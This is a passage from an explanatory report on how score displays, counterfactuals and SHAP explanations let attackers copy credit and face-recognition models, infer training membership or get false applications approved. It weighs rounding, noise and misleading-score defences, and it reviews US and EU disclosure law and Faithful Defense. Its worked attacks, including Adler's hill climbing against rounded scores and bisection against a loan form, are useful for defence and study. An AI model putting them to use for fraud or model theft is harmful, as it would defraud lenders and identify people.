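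The same conflict appears with more complicated models. DiCE chooses a set of counterfactuals by balancing how close they are to the real application against how different they are from each other. Aïvodji and colleagues had it return three, five or seven per query and found that the surrogate's fidelity rose with the number, and tended to rise when they put more weight on closeness and variety. Varied suggestions give an applicant more choice than nearly identical ones, but they also show an attacker distant parts of the boundary.

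Variety doesn't always help the applicant, though. In one example from the census data, DiCE looked for changes that would move a 33-year-old woman into the group earning over $50,000. One suggestion was a doctorate, $33,703 in capital gains and an hour less work a week. Another was a white-collar job with $99,985 in capital gains. She could hardly act on either, but an attacker could still use both to train a surrogate. Honest applicants would lose very little if suggestions like these were dropped.

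### Distance as a sign of who was in the training data

The first section mentioned an attack that uses the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual to infer whether the record was in the training data. For a lender's model, that could reveal that the person once borrowed from the lender. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, based the attack on the idea that training tends to push the decision boundary away from the records a model learns from, so a long distance suggests that the person's record was among them.

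The attacker needs only one reply about each person, but must already know that person's entries. In a stronger version, the attacker also trains models on similar data without the person's record, to estimate what distance to expect if the lender never used that record.

The 5% success rate given earlier for home-equity data comes from this stronger version of the attack, using counterfactuals from a program called CCHVAE. With two other programs, the attack identified 1.4% and 3.7% of the training records at the same false-alarm rate. Random guessing would identify 1%. On census and diabetes data, the attack identified between 1.0% and 1.6%.

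The signal was reversed for CCHVAE, which is designed to produce realistic applications. Short distances pointed to training records, probably because programs of this kind tend to generate examples that resemble their training data. An attacker who didn't know which program the lender used might therefore read the signal backwards, but in the experiments the attacker is assumed to know.

Oksuz and colleagues cite a larger effect from a 2026 study by Ezzeddine and colleagues. In that study, which used recordings of brain activity, adding counterfactuals to a membership attack raised its accuracy from 58% to 77%.

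Leakage seems to grow with the number of entries and with overfitting. In tests on artificial data, Pawelczyk and colleagues' attack on logistic regressions improved as the number of entries rose from 100 to 7,000. The Equifax networks mentioned earlier take 30 and 56 entries, so a well-built credit model of that size would probably leak little to this attack.

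## Rounding, bands and noise

A lender that wants to keep showing applicants a score can make it less precise. It can round 0.1192 to 10%, replace the number with a band such as "low", "medium" or "high", or add a random amount before displaying it. None of these changes the decision. With rounding or bands, most small edits leave the displayed value unchanged. With noise, an edit that helps still raises the displayed score on average, but the score may fall in any single reply.

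Rounding, bands and noise cannot protect a lender better than hiding the score. The applicant still learns the decision, so an attacker can ignore the score and use the methods for yes-or-no replies. Against the example lender, an attacker using those methods needed about 30 replies to find the decision rule and six to get one false application approved.

### Adler's attack on rounded face scores

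The oldest test comes from face recognition, where hill climbing can raise the score for how closely a picture matches the enrolled person. *On the vulnerability of face verification systems to hill-climbing attacks* (2010) reports that an attack guided by scores succeeded against over 85% of the accounts it targeted on two systems. In 2001, the BioAPI Consortium, which wrote a standard interface for biometric software, had advised returning only rounded scores. A small change to the picture would then usually leave the score the same, so the attacker would get no guidance from it.

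Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, got around this by keeping the picture right at the edge of a rounding step. The attacker starts with a collection of other people's faces and picks one that matches the target relatively well. The collection also supplies eigenfaces, which are patterns of light and dark that capture the main ways faces differ. The attacker then repeats these steps:

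1. Choose an eigenface and one quarter of the picture at random.
2. Add random noise to the diagonally opposite quarter, using bisection to find the smallest amount that lowers the displayed score by one step.
3. Add various amounts of the eigenface to the chosen quarter. The picture is now just below a step, so even a slight improvement brings the score back up.
4. Keep the amount that scored highest, remove the noise and start again.

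The same trick works on a loan form. If the example lender rounds to the nearest 10%, the usual applicant ($40,000 income, 0.8 of the credit limit used, two years in the job) sees 10%, and claiming a third year in the job doesn't change the display. With a stated income of $45,000, the extra year moves the display to 20%, because the true score with two years in the job is already 0.148 and the display changes at 0.15.

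Adler ran 3,000 rounds of the attack on a commercial face-recognition program. Each run took 135,000 comparisons and about two hours. Adler measured success by confidence, the probability that two pictures show the same person given their match score. For a typical target, confidence started at 0.229 and rose to these levels:

| Rounding step on the program's scale | Confidence reached |
|---|---|
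| 0.001 (effectively no rounding) | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 |
| 1.0 | 0.978 |

A rounding step of 1.0 corresponded to a change in confidence of up to 10.6%. Even with rounding this coarse, the attack got above 95% confidence for all five targets, but the resulting picture would not have fooled a system set to accept only 1% of impostors. Adler expected more rounds and more eigenfaces to improve the attack, and noted that such coarse rounding also removes much of the score's useful information. The paper concludes that rounding doesn't protect against the attack, which is fair for the finer steps but somewhat too strong for the coarsest.

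The method can also work on systems that don't report a score. In *Vulnerabilities in Biometric Encryption Systems*, Adler (2005) attacked a simplified scheme that releases a secret code when given the right face. The attack used the number of stored bits that agreed with each other as a coarse score, and raised that score step by step until the match was perfect. A web page that showed applicants how many of its checks they had passed would provide a similar count.

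### Rounding the example lender's scores

The attack on exact scores took four replies, one for the original application and one for a small change to each entry. Rounding spoils the arithmetic:

| Display | The four replies | Weights the attacker calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Four decimals | 0.1192, 0.1824, 0.1545, 0.1419 | 0.4999, −3.003, 0.2004 |
| Whole percentages | 12%, 18%, 15%, 14% | 0.48, −2.58, 0.18 |
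| Nearest 10% | 10%, 20%, 20%, 10% | 0.81, −8.11, 0 |

The true weights are 0.5, −3 and 0.2. With scores rounded to whole percentages, an attacker can still make a rough copy of the model. Rounding to the nearest 10% produces a useless copy, in which time in the job has no effect.

But the attacker can make bigger changes. Suppose the three variations are an income of $120,000, no credit in use and 22 years in the job. The page shows 90%, 60% and 90%, and the same arithmetic gives weights of 0.55, −3.25 and 0.22, all within 10% of the true values. This is partly luck, because trying credit use of 0.2 instead of zero would have given a credit weight of −3.7.

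To copy the model precisely, the attacker looks for the points where the displayed score changes. As the usual applicant's stated income rises, the displayed score changes from 10% to 20% at $45,308 and from 20% to 30% at $58,028. The true scores at those points are 0.15 and 0.25, so the extra $12,720 of income raises the log-odds by 0.636. The model's weight on income is therefore 0.5 per $10,000.

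The attacker then searches again for the change from 10% to 20%, altering one other entry each time. With three years in the job, the change comes $4,000 earlier. With a second credit file that has 0.7 of the limit in use, it comes $6,000 earlier. Finding all four points to within about $80 takes 33 replies and gives weights of 0.499, −2.97 and 0.199.

A precise copy therefore takes about as many applications as it does when the lender shows only decisions. However, rounded scores also reveal the scale of the weights, and so the probabilities, while yes-or-no replies reveal only the ratios between the weights. The attacker also doesn't need an approved application to start from, since the lender would have declined all 33 of these.

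Rounding is an even smaller obstacle to a borrower who wants one false application approved. The borrower sees scores of 10% at $40,000 and 30% at $60,000, and estimates from the log-odds that $72,500 will be enough. The lender declines that application but shows a score of 40%. The borrower uses it to make a new estimate of about $84,000, which the lender approves. The borrower needs four replies in total, compared with three when the lender shows exact scores.

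Rounding is a bigger obstacle to an applicant far from the threshold. Someone with z = −6 would see 0% until they had raised their stated income by about $61,000. With exact scores, the first extra $10,000 was enough to show that a higher income helped.

Bands work like very coarse rounding. Suppose the lender calls scores below 0.2 "low", scores from 0.2 up to the threshold "medium" and approvals "high". The usual applicant moves from low to medium at an income of $52,274. An attacker who doesn't know that the edge is at 0.2 can't work out any probabilities, but can still see how much this income shifts when another entry changes. The shifts give the ratios of the weights without any approvals. Two bands that matched the decision would avoid this, but the applicant would learn only whether they were approved.

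### Tests with fewer decimals

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks with scores rounded to between two and five decimal places. On logistic regressions with several outcomes, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but still far better than copies made from decisions alone. They tested nothing coarser than two decimals, or whole percentages, so the results don't show how well a ten-point scale would work.

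Rounding had more varied effects on decision trees, where the attack uses the score to tell one leaf from another. It made no difference to trees that predict a number, because the predicted number identified the leaf. For two of the trees that predict a category, rounding didn't weaken the attack until the scores had only two decimals. For the others, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to weaken it severely. A lender with a single decision tree might therefore gain a lot from hiding a few digits that no applicant would miss, but it would have to test its own tree to find out.

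More recent work on neural networks has found that rounding can look like a much stronger defense than it is if the attacker in the test doesn't adapt. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) tested an attack that makes small changes to an input and measures how the output responds. With outputs rounded to four decimal places, the attack scored 0.33 on a measure of how well it recovered the network's structure. When the attacker made changes 30 times as large, the score rose to 0.92. The test covered one network, and the paper doesn't claim that rounding can never prevent extraction.

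*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes a similar result, in which rounding stopped an attack until the attacker probed over larger intervals. *DivQAT* (2025) states that cutting digits off the scores is ineffective against the best current attackers.

### Adding random noise

Suppose the example lender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score it displays. Claiming a third year in the job raises the usual applicant's true score from 0.119 to 0.142. If an attacker saw only one noisy score for each version of the application, the extra year would appear to lower the score more than a third of the time.

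If the noise is fresh for every reply, the attacker can submit the same application repeatedly and average the results. The error left after n replies is:

standard deviation of the noise / √n

A hundred repeats therefore cut the noise tenfold, to 0.005, which is small enough for the attacker to see that the extra year helps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, prove that for normally distributed noise, no other way of combining the replies can guarantee a smaller error. So noise does make the attack more work, and the lender can calculate how much. Repeating the query takes a lot of effort if every reply requires a full application, but little on an eligibility page that allows unlimited free checks.

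The noise must also affect only the displayed score. If the lender based its decision on the noisy score, a borrower with a true score of 0.407 would get approved about once in 30 tries by resubmitting the same form.

A better method is to fix the noise for each application, for example by calculating it from the entries and a secret key. The same application then always gets the same score, so submitting it again reveals nothing new. To average out the noise, the attacker has to find slightly different applications with almost the same true score. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes an existing attack that averages the replies to slightly altered inputs in this way.

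On a form that accepts any whole-dollar income, the attacker can easily enter every income from $40,000 to $40,099 and average the 100 scores, each with different noise, while the true score barely changes. The lender could apply the same noise to all incomes within a $5,000 range, which would force the attacker to spread the queries more widely. But an attacker building a copy would probably do that anyway. The example lender's model has only four unknown numbers, so a formula fitted to several hundred varied applications would average out most of the noise. Wang and colleagues say their proof covers recovering the true scores for one input and doesn't set a minimum number of queries for copying a model.

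Their system adds noise only for accounts the provider has flagged as suspicious, and everyone else gets unmodified scores. At stronger settings, the noise also changes some of the predicted labels. This may be acceptable for a company selling access to an image classifier, because a wrongly flagged customer gets worse service instead of losing the account. A lender that did the same would give some honest applicants the wrong decision.

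### Scores that mislead a search

Some defences replace random noise with deliberate distortion. They leave the decision alone but change the displayed scores so that an attacker searching for a higher one goes the wrong way. One of the best known, from 2022, is called AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers). Its simplest version divides the scale into intervals and reverses the order of the scores within each one. With intervals of ten percentage points, the example lender would display:

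| Income | True score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0.119 | 0.181 |
| $50,000 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| $60,000 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| $70,000 | 0.378 | 0.322 |

A hill-climbing borrower who tries $50,000 sees the score fall and undoes the change, but one who goes straight to $60,000 sees it rise. The trick therefore works only against small steps, which is a weakness for a lender because applicants can make large changes on a form. These defences were developed to stop attacks on images, where each change has to be too small for a person to notice.

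Even on images, the reversal fails once the attacker expects it. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, modified a standard attack so that it starts looking for lower scores whenever it stops finding higher ones, and switches back when it gets stuck again. They also tried a version that sometimes accepts a worse result, in order to escape dead ends. On one image model, the share of 1,000 photographs that it still classified correctly after each attack was:

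| Defence | Standard attack | Attack that reverses when stuck | Attack that sometimes accepts worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 61.5% |
| AAA, simplest version | 79.9% | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| AAA, wave-shaped version | 61.7% | 41.5% | 62.6% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

Fu and colleagues' Dashed Line Defense cuts each interval into narrow strips. The displayed score moves with the true score in one strip and against it in the next, so the attacker can't tell whether a change in the displayed score means the true score rose or fell. Its worst result was 66.3%, compared with 17.5% and 41.5% for the two versions of AAA. But Fu and colleagues also chose the attacks, and someone else may find a stronger one.

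Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) describe a defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that calculates the distortion separately for each input, so that the scores suggest a direction as different as possible from the one that would help the attacker. The distortion isn't random, so averaging repeated replies doesn't remove it. In one test on small photographs, with a limit of 1,000 queries each, the defence cut an attack's success rate from 87.76% to 4.15%. In tests with a different model and larger photographs, the better of two attacks designed to get around such defences succeeded 30.12% of the time against this defence, compared with 40.53% against AAA and 36.19% against a method that randomly rescales the scores.

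Protection of this kind requires large distortions. Javeri and colleagues found that the total change across all the scores in a reply averaged 0.58. In a model with only two outcomes, approve and decline, a change of that size would move the displayed score by 29 percentage points. The method may not work on such a model, because the formula steers the attacker by changing how the scores for many outcomes relate to each other. With two outcomes, one score always falls by as much as the other rises, so the formula can weaken the signal but can't change its direction.

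Other methods distort scores to make an attacker's copy of the model less accurate. *DivQAT* lists several, including Adaptive Misinformation, which adds heavy noise when an input looks unlike normal data, and MAD, which simulates the attacker's copy and picks the distortion that would harm it most. Adaptive Misinformation could treat an applicant with unusual but real finances as an attacker.

Fu and colleagues also point out that their defence does nothing against attacks that use only the decision, which is true of any method that leaves decisions unchanged. On images, these attacks usually take many queries, so forcing an attacker to switch to one is worthwhile. A dishonest borrower facing the example lender would need only three more replies, so the image tests overstate what a lender would gain.

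### Protecting the score but not the explanation

Blurring the score doesn't help if the same information reaches the attacker another way. If the example lender rounds to the nearest 10% but also shows exact SHAP values, an attacker who knows the comparison person's result can add those values to that result to recover the exact score. The lender also has to round on its own server. Otherwise the exact score may reach the browser, as credit scores did in the Experian case.

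*MemGuard* (2019) adds carefully chosen noise to a model's scores to confuse attacks that infer whether a person's record was in the training data. It leaves the predicted label unchanged and limits the average distortion of the scores. It was effective in the original tests, but *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) criticised those tests for leaving out attackers who adapt to the defence.

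MemGuard is even less effective when the model also provides explanations. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which MemGuard altered the scores but not the feature-importance explanations. Attacks that used the explanations still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885, compared with 0.915 to 0.931 in a representative set of tests on images without the defence. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so guessing would give 0.5.

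A newer comparison in *TIER* (2026) supports the same conclusion. With SHAP explanations, MemGuard lowered the attack's balanced accuracy by at most three percentage points across five settings and made no difference in two of them. Adding noise to the explanations is a separate remedy with its own drawbacks.

### What honest applicants lose

According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), the aim of altering a model's outputs is to seriously hinder extraction while affecting legitimate users as little as possible. Proofpoint's customers could remove the scores, but a loan applicant may need the score to decide whether to apply, or to see whether paying off debt is helping.

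Coarse rounding does little harm to the first of these uses. Someone deciding whether to risk a hard search on their credit file needs to know whether their chance of approval is closer to 10% or 80%. Knowing that it is 11.9% adds almost nothing. MoneySuperMarket's ten-point scale is precise enough for this decision.

Rounding is worse for tracking progress. If the usual applicant pays the card down from 0.8 of the limit to 0.72, the true score rises from 0.119 to 0.147, but the page still shows 10%. The applicant may reasonably conclude the payment made no difference. Written advice that paying down the card helps would prevent some of this confusion, but a dishonest borrower would also learn from it which entry matters.

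The lender should also put one of its rounding steps at the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the lender rounds to the nearest 10%, a declined applicant with a score of 0.46 and an approved one with 0.54 both see 50%. If it rounds down instead, the display changes to 50% exactly where the decision changes. This shows an attacker where the threshold is, but the decision reveals that anyway.

Fresh noise is harder to justify. An ordinary applicant could check twice in one afternoon and see 8% and then 16% without changing anything on the form. Fixed noise avoids this problem, but two people with almost identical finances could still see noticeably different scores.

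Reshaped scores do the most harm because they can give applicants false information about their finances. Under the simplest version of AAA, a borrower whose real income rises from $40,000 to $50,000 would see the score fall from 18% to 12%, even though the lender's model rates the borrower as more likely to repay.

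## What the law says applicants must be told

A lender can round, blur or hide its scores, but the law requires it to tell refused applicants some things. In the United States, it must give its main reasons for the refusal and any credit score it relied on. In the European Union, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and for the credit profile behind it. These rules don't normally require a lender to reveal its model's weights.

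| Rule | Score | Explanation | What would have changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Not required | The main reasons | Not required |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Any credit score used in the refusal | The key factors behind that score | Not required |
| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | The credit profile, on request | How the firm used the person's data | One acceptable way to explain |
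| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Not required | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not required |

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details, including the duty to give reasons. Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires those reasons to be specific, so a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

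The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, says that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant might not see how it relates to repayment. The comment doesn't set a number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

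The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The example lender could tell its usual applicant ($40,000 income, 0.8 of the credit limit used, two years in the job) that the reasons were "share of credit limit in use" and "income". It could withhold the score of 0.119 and the fact that an income of $80,000 would have been enough.

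Leaving out the direction of a reason hides very little when the reason is income, because everyone knows that lenders prefer higher incomes. It hides more when the reason is the age of a car. A fraudster who sees only that reason can't tell whether to claim an older or a newer car, and an honest applicant thinking of replacing theirs can't tell which would help.

The reasons a lender gives for a refusal can reveal more when it checks applications in two stages. If an application passes the scoring model but an underwriter refuses it, the lender must give reasons from the underwriter's review. An attacker whose refusal letter mentions only factors the model doesn't use can guess that the false application passed the model. This guess is less reliable when both stages consider the same factors.

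A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it took the full 30 days every time, a ten-step bisection would take about ten months, but honest applicants would also have to wait 30 days for each decision.

Free eligibility checks can fall under the same rules. If a US lender looks at a visitor's details and describes the terms they could qualify for, it may treat the exchange as an inquiry, which doesn't require it to give reasons. If it tells the visitor that it wouldn't approve them, it has refused an application. A lender whose page turns down a series of made-up applicants could therefore have to provide a list of reasons each time. Listing only the available offers may avoid this, but an attacker can still infer a rejection from a missing offer.

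### The credit score in the letter

According to the same CFPB comment, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing someone to disclose the score in the letter, along with up to four key factors that lowered it. The limit is five if one of those factors is the number of recent inquiries on the credit file. A list of notice requirements reposted by RegAlert also includes the date of the score and the name of whoever supplied it.

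The key factors can't replace the principal reasons. A bureau's score might be low because of missed payments, while the lender refused the application because the applicant hadn't been in their job long. The applicant would then need both lists to understand what happened.

A bureau's score in a refusal letter, like the scores in FICO's apps, is much less useful to an attacker than the lender's own score would be. The comment doesn't address whether a number like the example lender's 0.119, which mixes bureau data with what the applicant typed in, counts as a credit score for this purpose.

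Many companies show more than this minimum. Neither the reasons rule nor the score rule requires a lender to offer monthly scores in an app, an estimated chance of approval before a customer applies, SHAP values or counterfactual explanations. Lenders provide these because customers find them useful, and they could make them less detailed without changing their refusal letters.

### What remains after the CFPB withdrew its guidance

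In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must still give specific reasons for their decisions even when their algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI can't tick reasons from its sample forms if those reasons aren't accurate.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

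The underlying duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The official comment on accurate reasons isn't on the withdrawn list, and it already rules out ticking "insufficient credit experience" when the real reason was something else. CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations and was last checked for updates on August 24, 2026, still carries the sample refusal notice with its section for principal reasons. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that federal and state enforcement, supervision and private lawsuits continue.

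Applicants can no longer cite an explicit agency view on how the duty applies to complex models. The comment mentions credit scoring systems but not neural networks. Lenders may now find it easier to argue that a vague reason is specific enough, and applicants who disagree will have to rely on the wording of the regulation.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in the EU. Its rules on automated decisions apply when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation's introductory text gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online with no human involvement. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

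The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy. D&B told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything more. The score it sent her, however, indicated very good credit standing.

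The Vienna court hearing the dispute appointed an expert, who thought D&B should hand over the following:

- CK's personal data used in the assessment
- the mathematical formula
- the value it gave her for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different answers earned the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. For the example lender, the formula alone would give an attacker the whole model without any queries. The ranges are like the bins that Tramèr and colleagues had to find by trial and error on Amazon's service.

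The Court of Justice took a narrower view. It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles D&B had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data D&B had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which reveals a point on the decision boundary in one reply. But the Court said only that the Vienna court could accept such an explanation, so firms may explain their decisions in other ways.

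CK could also ask for the score. The Court held that if D&B had sent the phone company a different profile from the one it showed her, she could get the profile it sent through her general right of access to her data. That right covers data a firm generates about someone as well as data it collects. An EU lender can leave scores off its website but may therefore still have to give one to a customer who asks.

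Access requests would be a slow way to attack a model. The GDPR's introductory text provides for exercising the right of access "at reasonable intervals", and Article 15 allows a fee for further copies of the data. Each request also covers one person's data, so an attacker who wanted explanations of many different applications would need many refused applicants to request them.

### Trade secrets and suspected fraud

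Under the Court's ruling, an EU firm that considers part of an explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

The judgment concerns trade secrets and other people's data, and doesn't discuss attackers. A lender could probably raise a security objection through the same procedure, at least where the formula is also a trade secret. Separately, Article 23 of the GDPR allows the EU and its member states to pass laws that restrict the right of access in order to prevent or detect crime. Those laws must be necessary and proportionate, and must respect the essence of the right. A lender can't create such an exception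 in its own terms and conditions.

The CFPB's comment contains no exception for security, suspected fraud or trade secrets. The lack of a trade-secret exception causes lenders little difficulty, because they never have to disclose their formulas or explain why a factor mattered.

Disclosure is more awkward when the lender suspects fraud, because it must name any single negative factor in someone's record that triggers an automatic refusal. If the example lender refused every applicant whose stated employer it couldn't trace, it would apparently have to give that as the reason. One of the CFPB's sample reasons, "Unable to verify employment", would fit. A fraudster would learn that the employment claim had failed, but not whether the lender had phoned the employer, searched a company register or noticed a badly forged payslip.

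### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have serious effects and rely on systems in the Act's high-risk list, including systems for credit, recruitment, and life and health insurance. Unlike the GDPR rule, it can apply when a person makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

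The wording is closest to requiring a reason list. It doesn't mention scores, weights or the changes that would have led to approval.

The high-risk list allows some secrecy about fraud checks. The creditworthiness entry excludes systems used to detect financial fraud, and the remote biometric identification entry excludes checks whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Someone who fails an ordinary face check may therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still give them one.

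It is unclear whether the Article 86 right to an explanation has taken effect in practice. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections now apply to credit, recruitment and insurance systems from December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the same change. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 did not move. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the plain wording the right already applies.

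But the provision that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply yet. A lender could argue that its credit model isn't legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't cover it before then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists. The applicant's reading seems to fit the new timetable better, because the amending law could have postponed Article 86 and didn't, but a court may have to decide.

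According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that kept the same credit model might therefore have no duties under Article 86 even in 2028. It would still have to answer requests under the GDPR if the model made decisions on its own.

### The lawsuit over Eightfold's hiring scores

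Regulation B applies only to credit, so it gives a rejected job applicant in the US no right to reasons. The FCRA has separate rules for employers that use a "consumer report", such as a background check. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* explains that an employer that might reject someone because of a report must first give them a copy and a chance to respond. If the employer then rejects them, it must send a final notice.

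A lawsuit against Eightfold, whose software gives employers a match score for each applicant, could extend these rules to AI hiring scores. Two rejected applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in a California state court in January 2026, and the case is now in federal court. They claim that Eightfold compiled personal data about them without the necessary disclosures or consent, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The software allegedly also labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before any human had read their applications.

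The main question is whether Eightfold acts as a consumer reporting agency or just supplies software. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold scrapes data from outside sources and that some of this data is wrong or incomplete. Eightfold denies this, and a spokesperson quoted by Jacobs in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* said that its systems use only information from candidates and employers. In its motion to dismiss, reported by MLex in *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argued that the FCRA doesn't cover software that employers use internally to analyse what applicants have told them.

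TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports the company. It argues that the FCRA regulates whoever runs a reporting service, and that a firm selling database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it. The comparison is a little generous to Eightfold, since ordinary database software doesn't rate people. But the argument would be strong if each employer supplied all the data about its own applicants and kept the results to itself.

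Eightfold also says that its models draw on more than a billion professional profiles. That doesn't show whether they look up anything new about the person being scored, because a model can learn from those profiles without doing so.

The plaintiffs can no longer rely on CFPB guidance. A 2024 circular indicated that algorithmic scores used in hiring were likely to be consumer reports, but the agency withdrew it on the same day as its guidance on complex credit models.

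The court has not yet ruled on Eightfold's motion. The company filed its final brief on July 9, 2026. According to Mondaq, the court cancelled an August hearing and decided to rule from the written arguments. The National Law Review's *Consumer Protection Litigation Hits a 10-Year High and AI Adds New Questions* also describes the claims as pending. If the court denies the motion, the case will continue, and the applicants will still have to prove their allegations.

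If the plaintiffs won, an employer would probably have to show an applicant the match score before rejecting them because of it. By contrast, Regulation B lets a lender give its reasons without disclosing its own score. An applicant who invents experience could use the match score to compare two versions of a résumé. But Eightfold's scores move in half-point steps, and getting each score would require a real job application. The Resume Evaluator on Maine's job site already gives faster feedback without an application.

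State law may fill some of the gap. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, Colorado has replaced its original AI law with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and imposes narrower notice and disclosure duties.

### Security as an excuse

Any firm can claim that explaining its decisions would help fraudsters, and a refused applicant has no easy way to test the claim. In CK's case, D&B was relying on trade secrecy while the Vienna court saw clear signs that the information D&B had given her was wrong. If the company's objection had settled the matter, she would have had little chance of finding out why a supposedly good score had led to a refusal.

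Firms can reply that the risk is real. A few SHAP reports or counterfactuals are enough to copy the example lender's model, so even a lender with nothing to hide has reason to worry. This is a good reason not to publish the formula that the Vienna expert asked for, but a much weaker reason to refuse to name any factors. An attacker must submit a full application to get each refusal letter, and the letter reveals much less.

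US credit law lets lenders keep their formulas secret, but they must tell applicants the main reasons for a decision, and a general worry about fraud doesn't excuse them. Under EU law, what a firm must disclose depends more on the circumstances, and an authority or court can inspect what the firm wants to keep secret.

The EU approach is better at uncovering a false excuse, because someone independent can compare the explanation with the model. It can also be so slow that few people would pursue a dispute over a small contract to the end. In CK's case, which concerned a €10-a-month phone contract, an Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but she was still trying to get the information when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025.

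## True explanations that reveal less

A lender that must give true reasons for a refusal still has some choice about how much those reasons reveal. Faithful Defense, a method from Zhong and colleagues, adds conditions to the real reason so that the explanation remains true but applies to fewer people, and an attacker learns less from each refusal. The drawback is that some of the conditions had no effect on the decision, and the applicant can't tell which.

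### Models made of if-then rules

Faithful Defense works on decision sets, which are lists of rules in no particular order. Each rule has one or more conditions, and the lender refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. A version of the example lender built in this way might have two rules:

- Refuse if income is below $50,000 and credit use is above 0.5.
- Refuse if income is below $20,000.

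The usual applicant ($40,000 income, 80% of the credit limit used, two years in the job) meets only the $50,000 rule. Showing that rule would be the simplest explanation, but it would reveal the decision for everyone with such an income and credit use, regardless of their time in the job. An attacker could copy the whole model from two refusals, one under each rule.

Lenders can convert some other models into decision sets. A decision tree becomes one if the lender writes out every path that ends in a refusal. Zhong and colleagues also describe how to convert a model that sorts each entry into a bin and adds up the bins' points, as many credit scorecards do.

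### Adding a condition that made no difference

Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income under $5,000, and a 20-year-old who earns less than that applies. Under Faithful Defense, the lender can give the reason as "income under $5,000 and age 20 or under". This explanation doesn't reveal that the lender refused the applicant because of income alone, and would also refuse a 45-year-old with the same income.

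Zhong and colleagues call an explanation e faithful if it contains every condition of a rule r that the applicant met:

r ⊆ e

The explanation must include all of the rule's conditions and can add others, so everyone who fits the explanation also fits the rule and is refused. It doesn't have to cover every rule the applicant met. Someone refused for both low income and unemployment might be told only about income, with a note that there may be other reasons.

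To choose the extra conditions, the lender searches for the ones that leave the fewest people in its own data who fit the explanation. Suppose the example lender's form also asks about housing and savings, and 200 past applicants met the $50,000 rule. The search might find:

| Condition added | Past applicants who still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Rents a home | 120 |
| Has savings under $1,000 | 90 |
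| Less than three years in the job | 60 |

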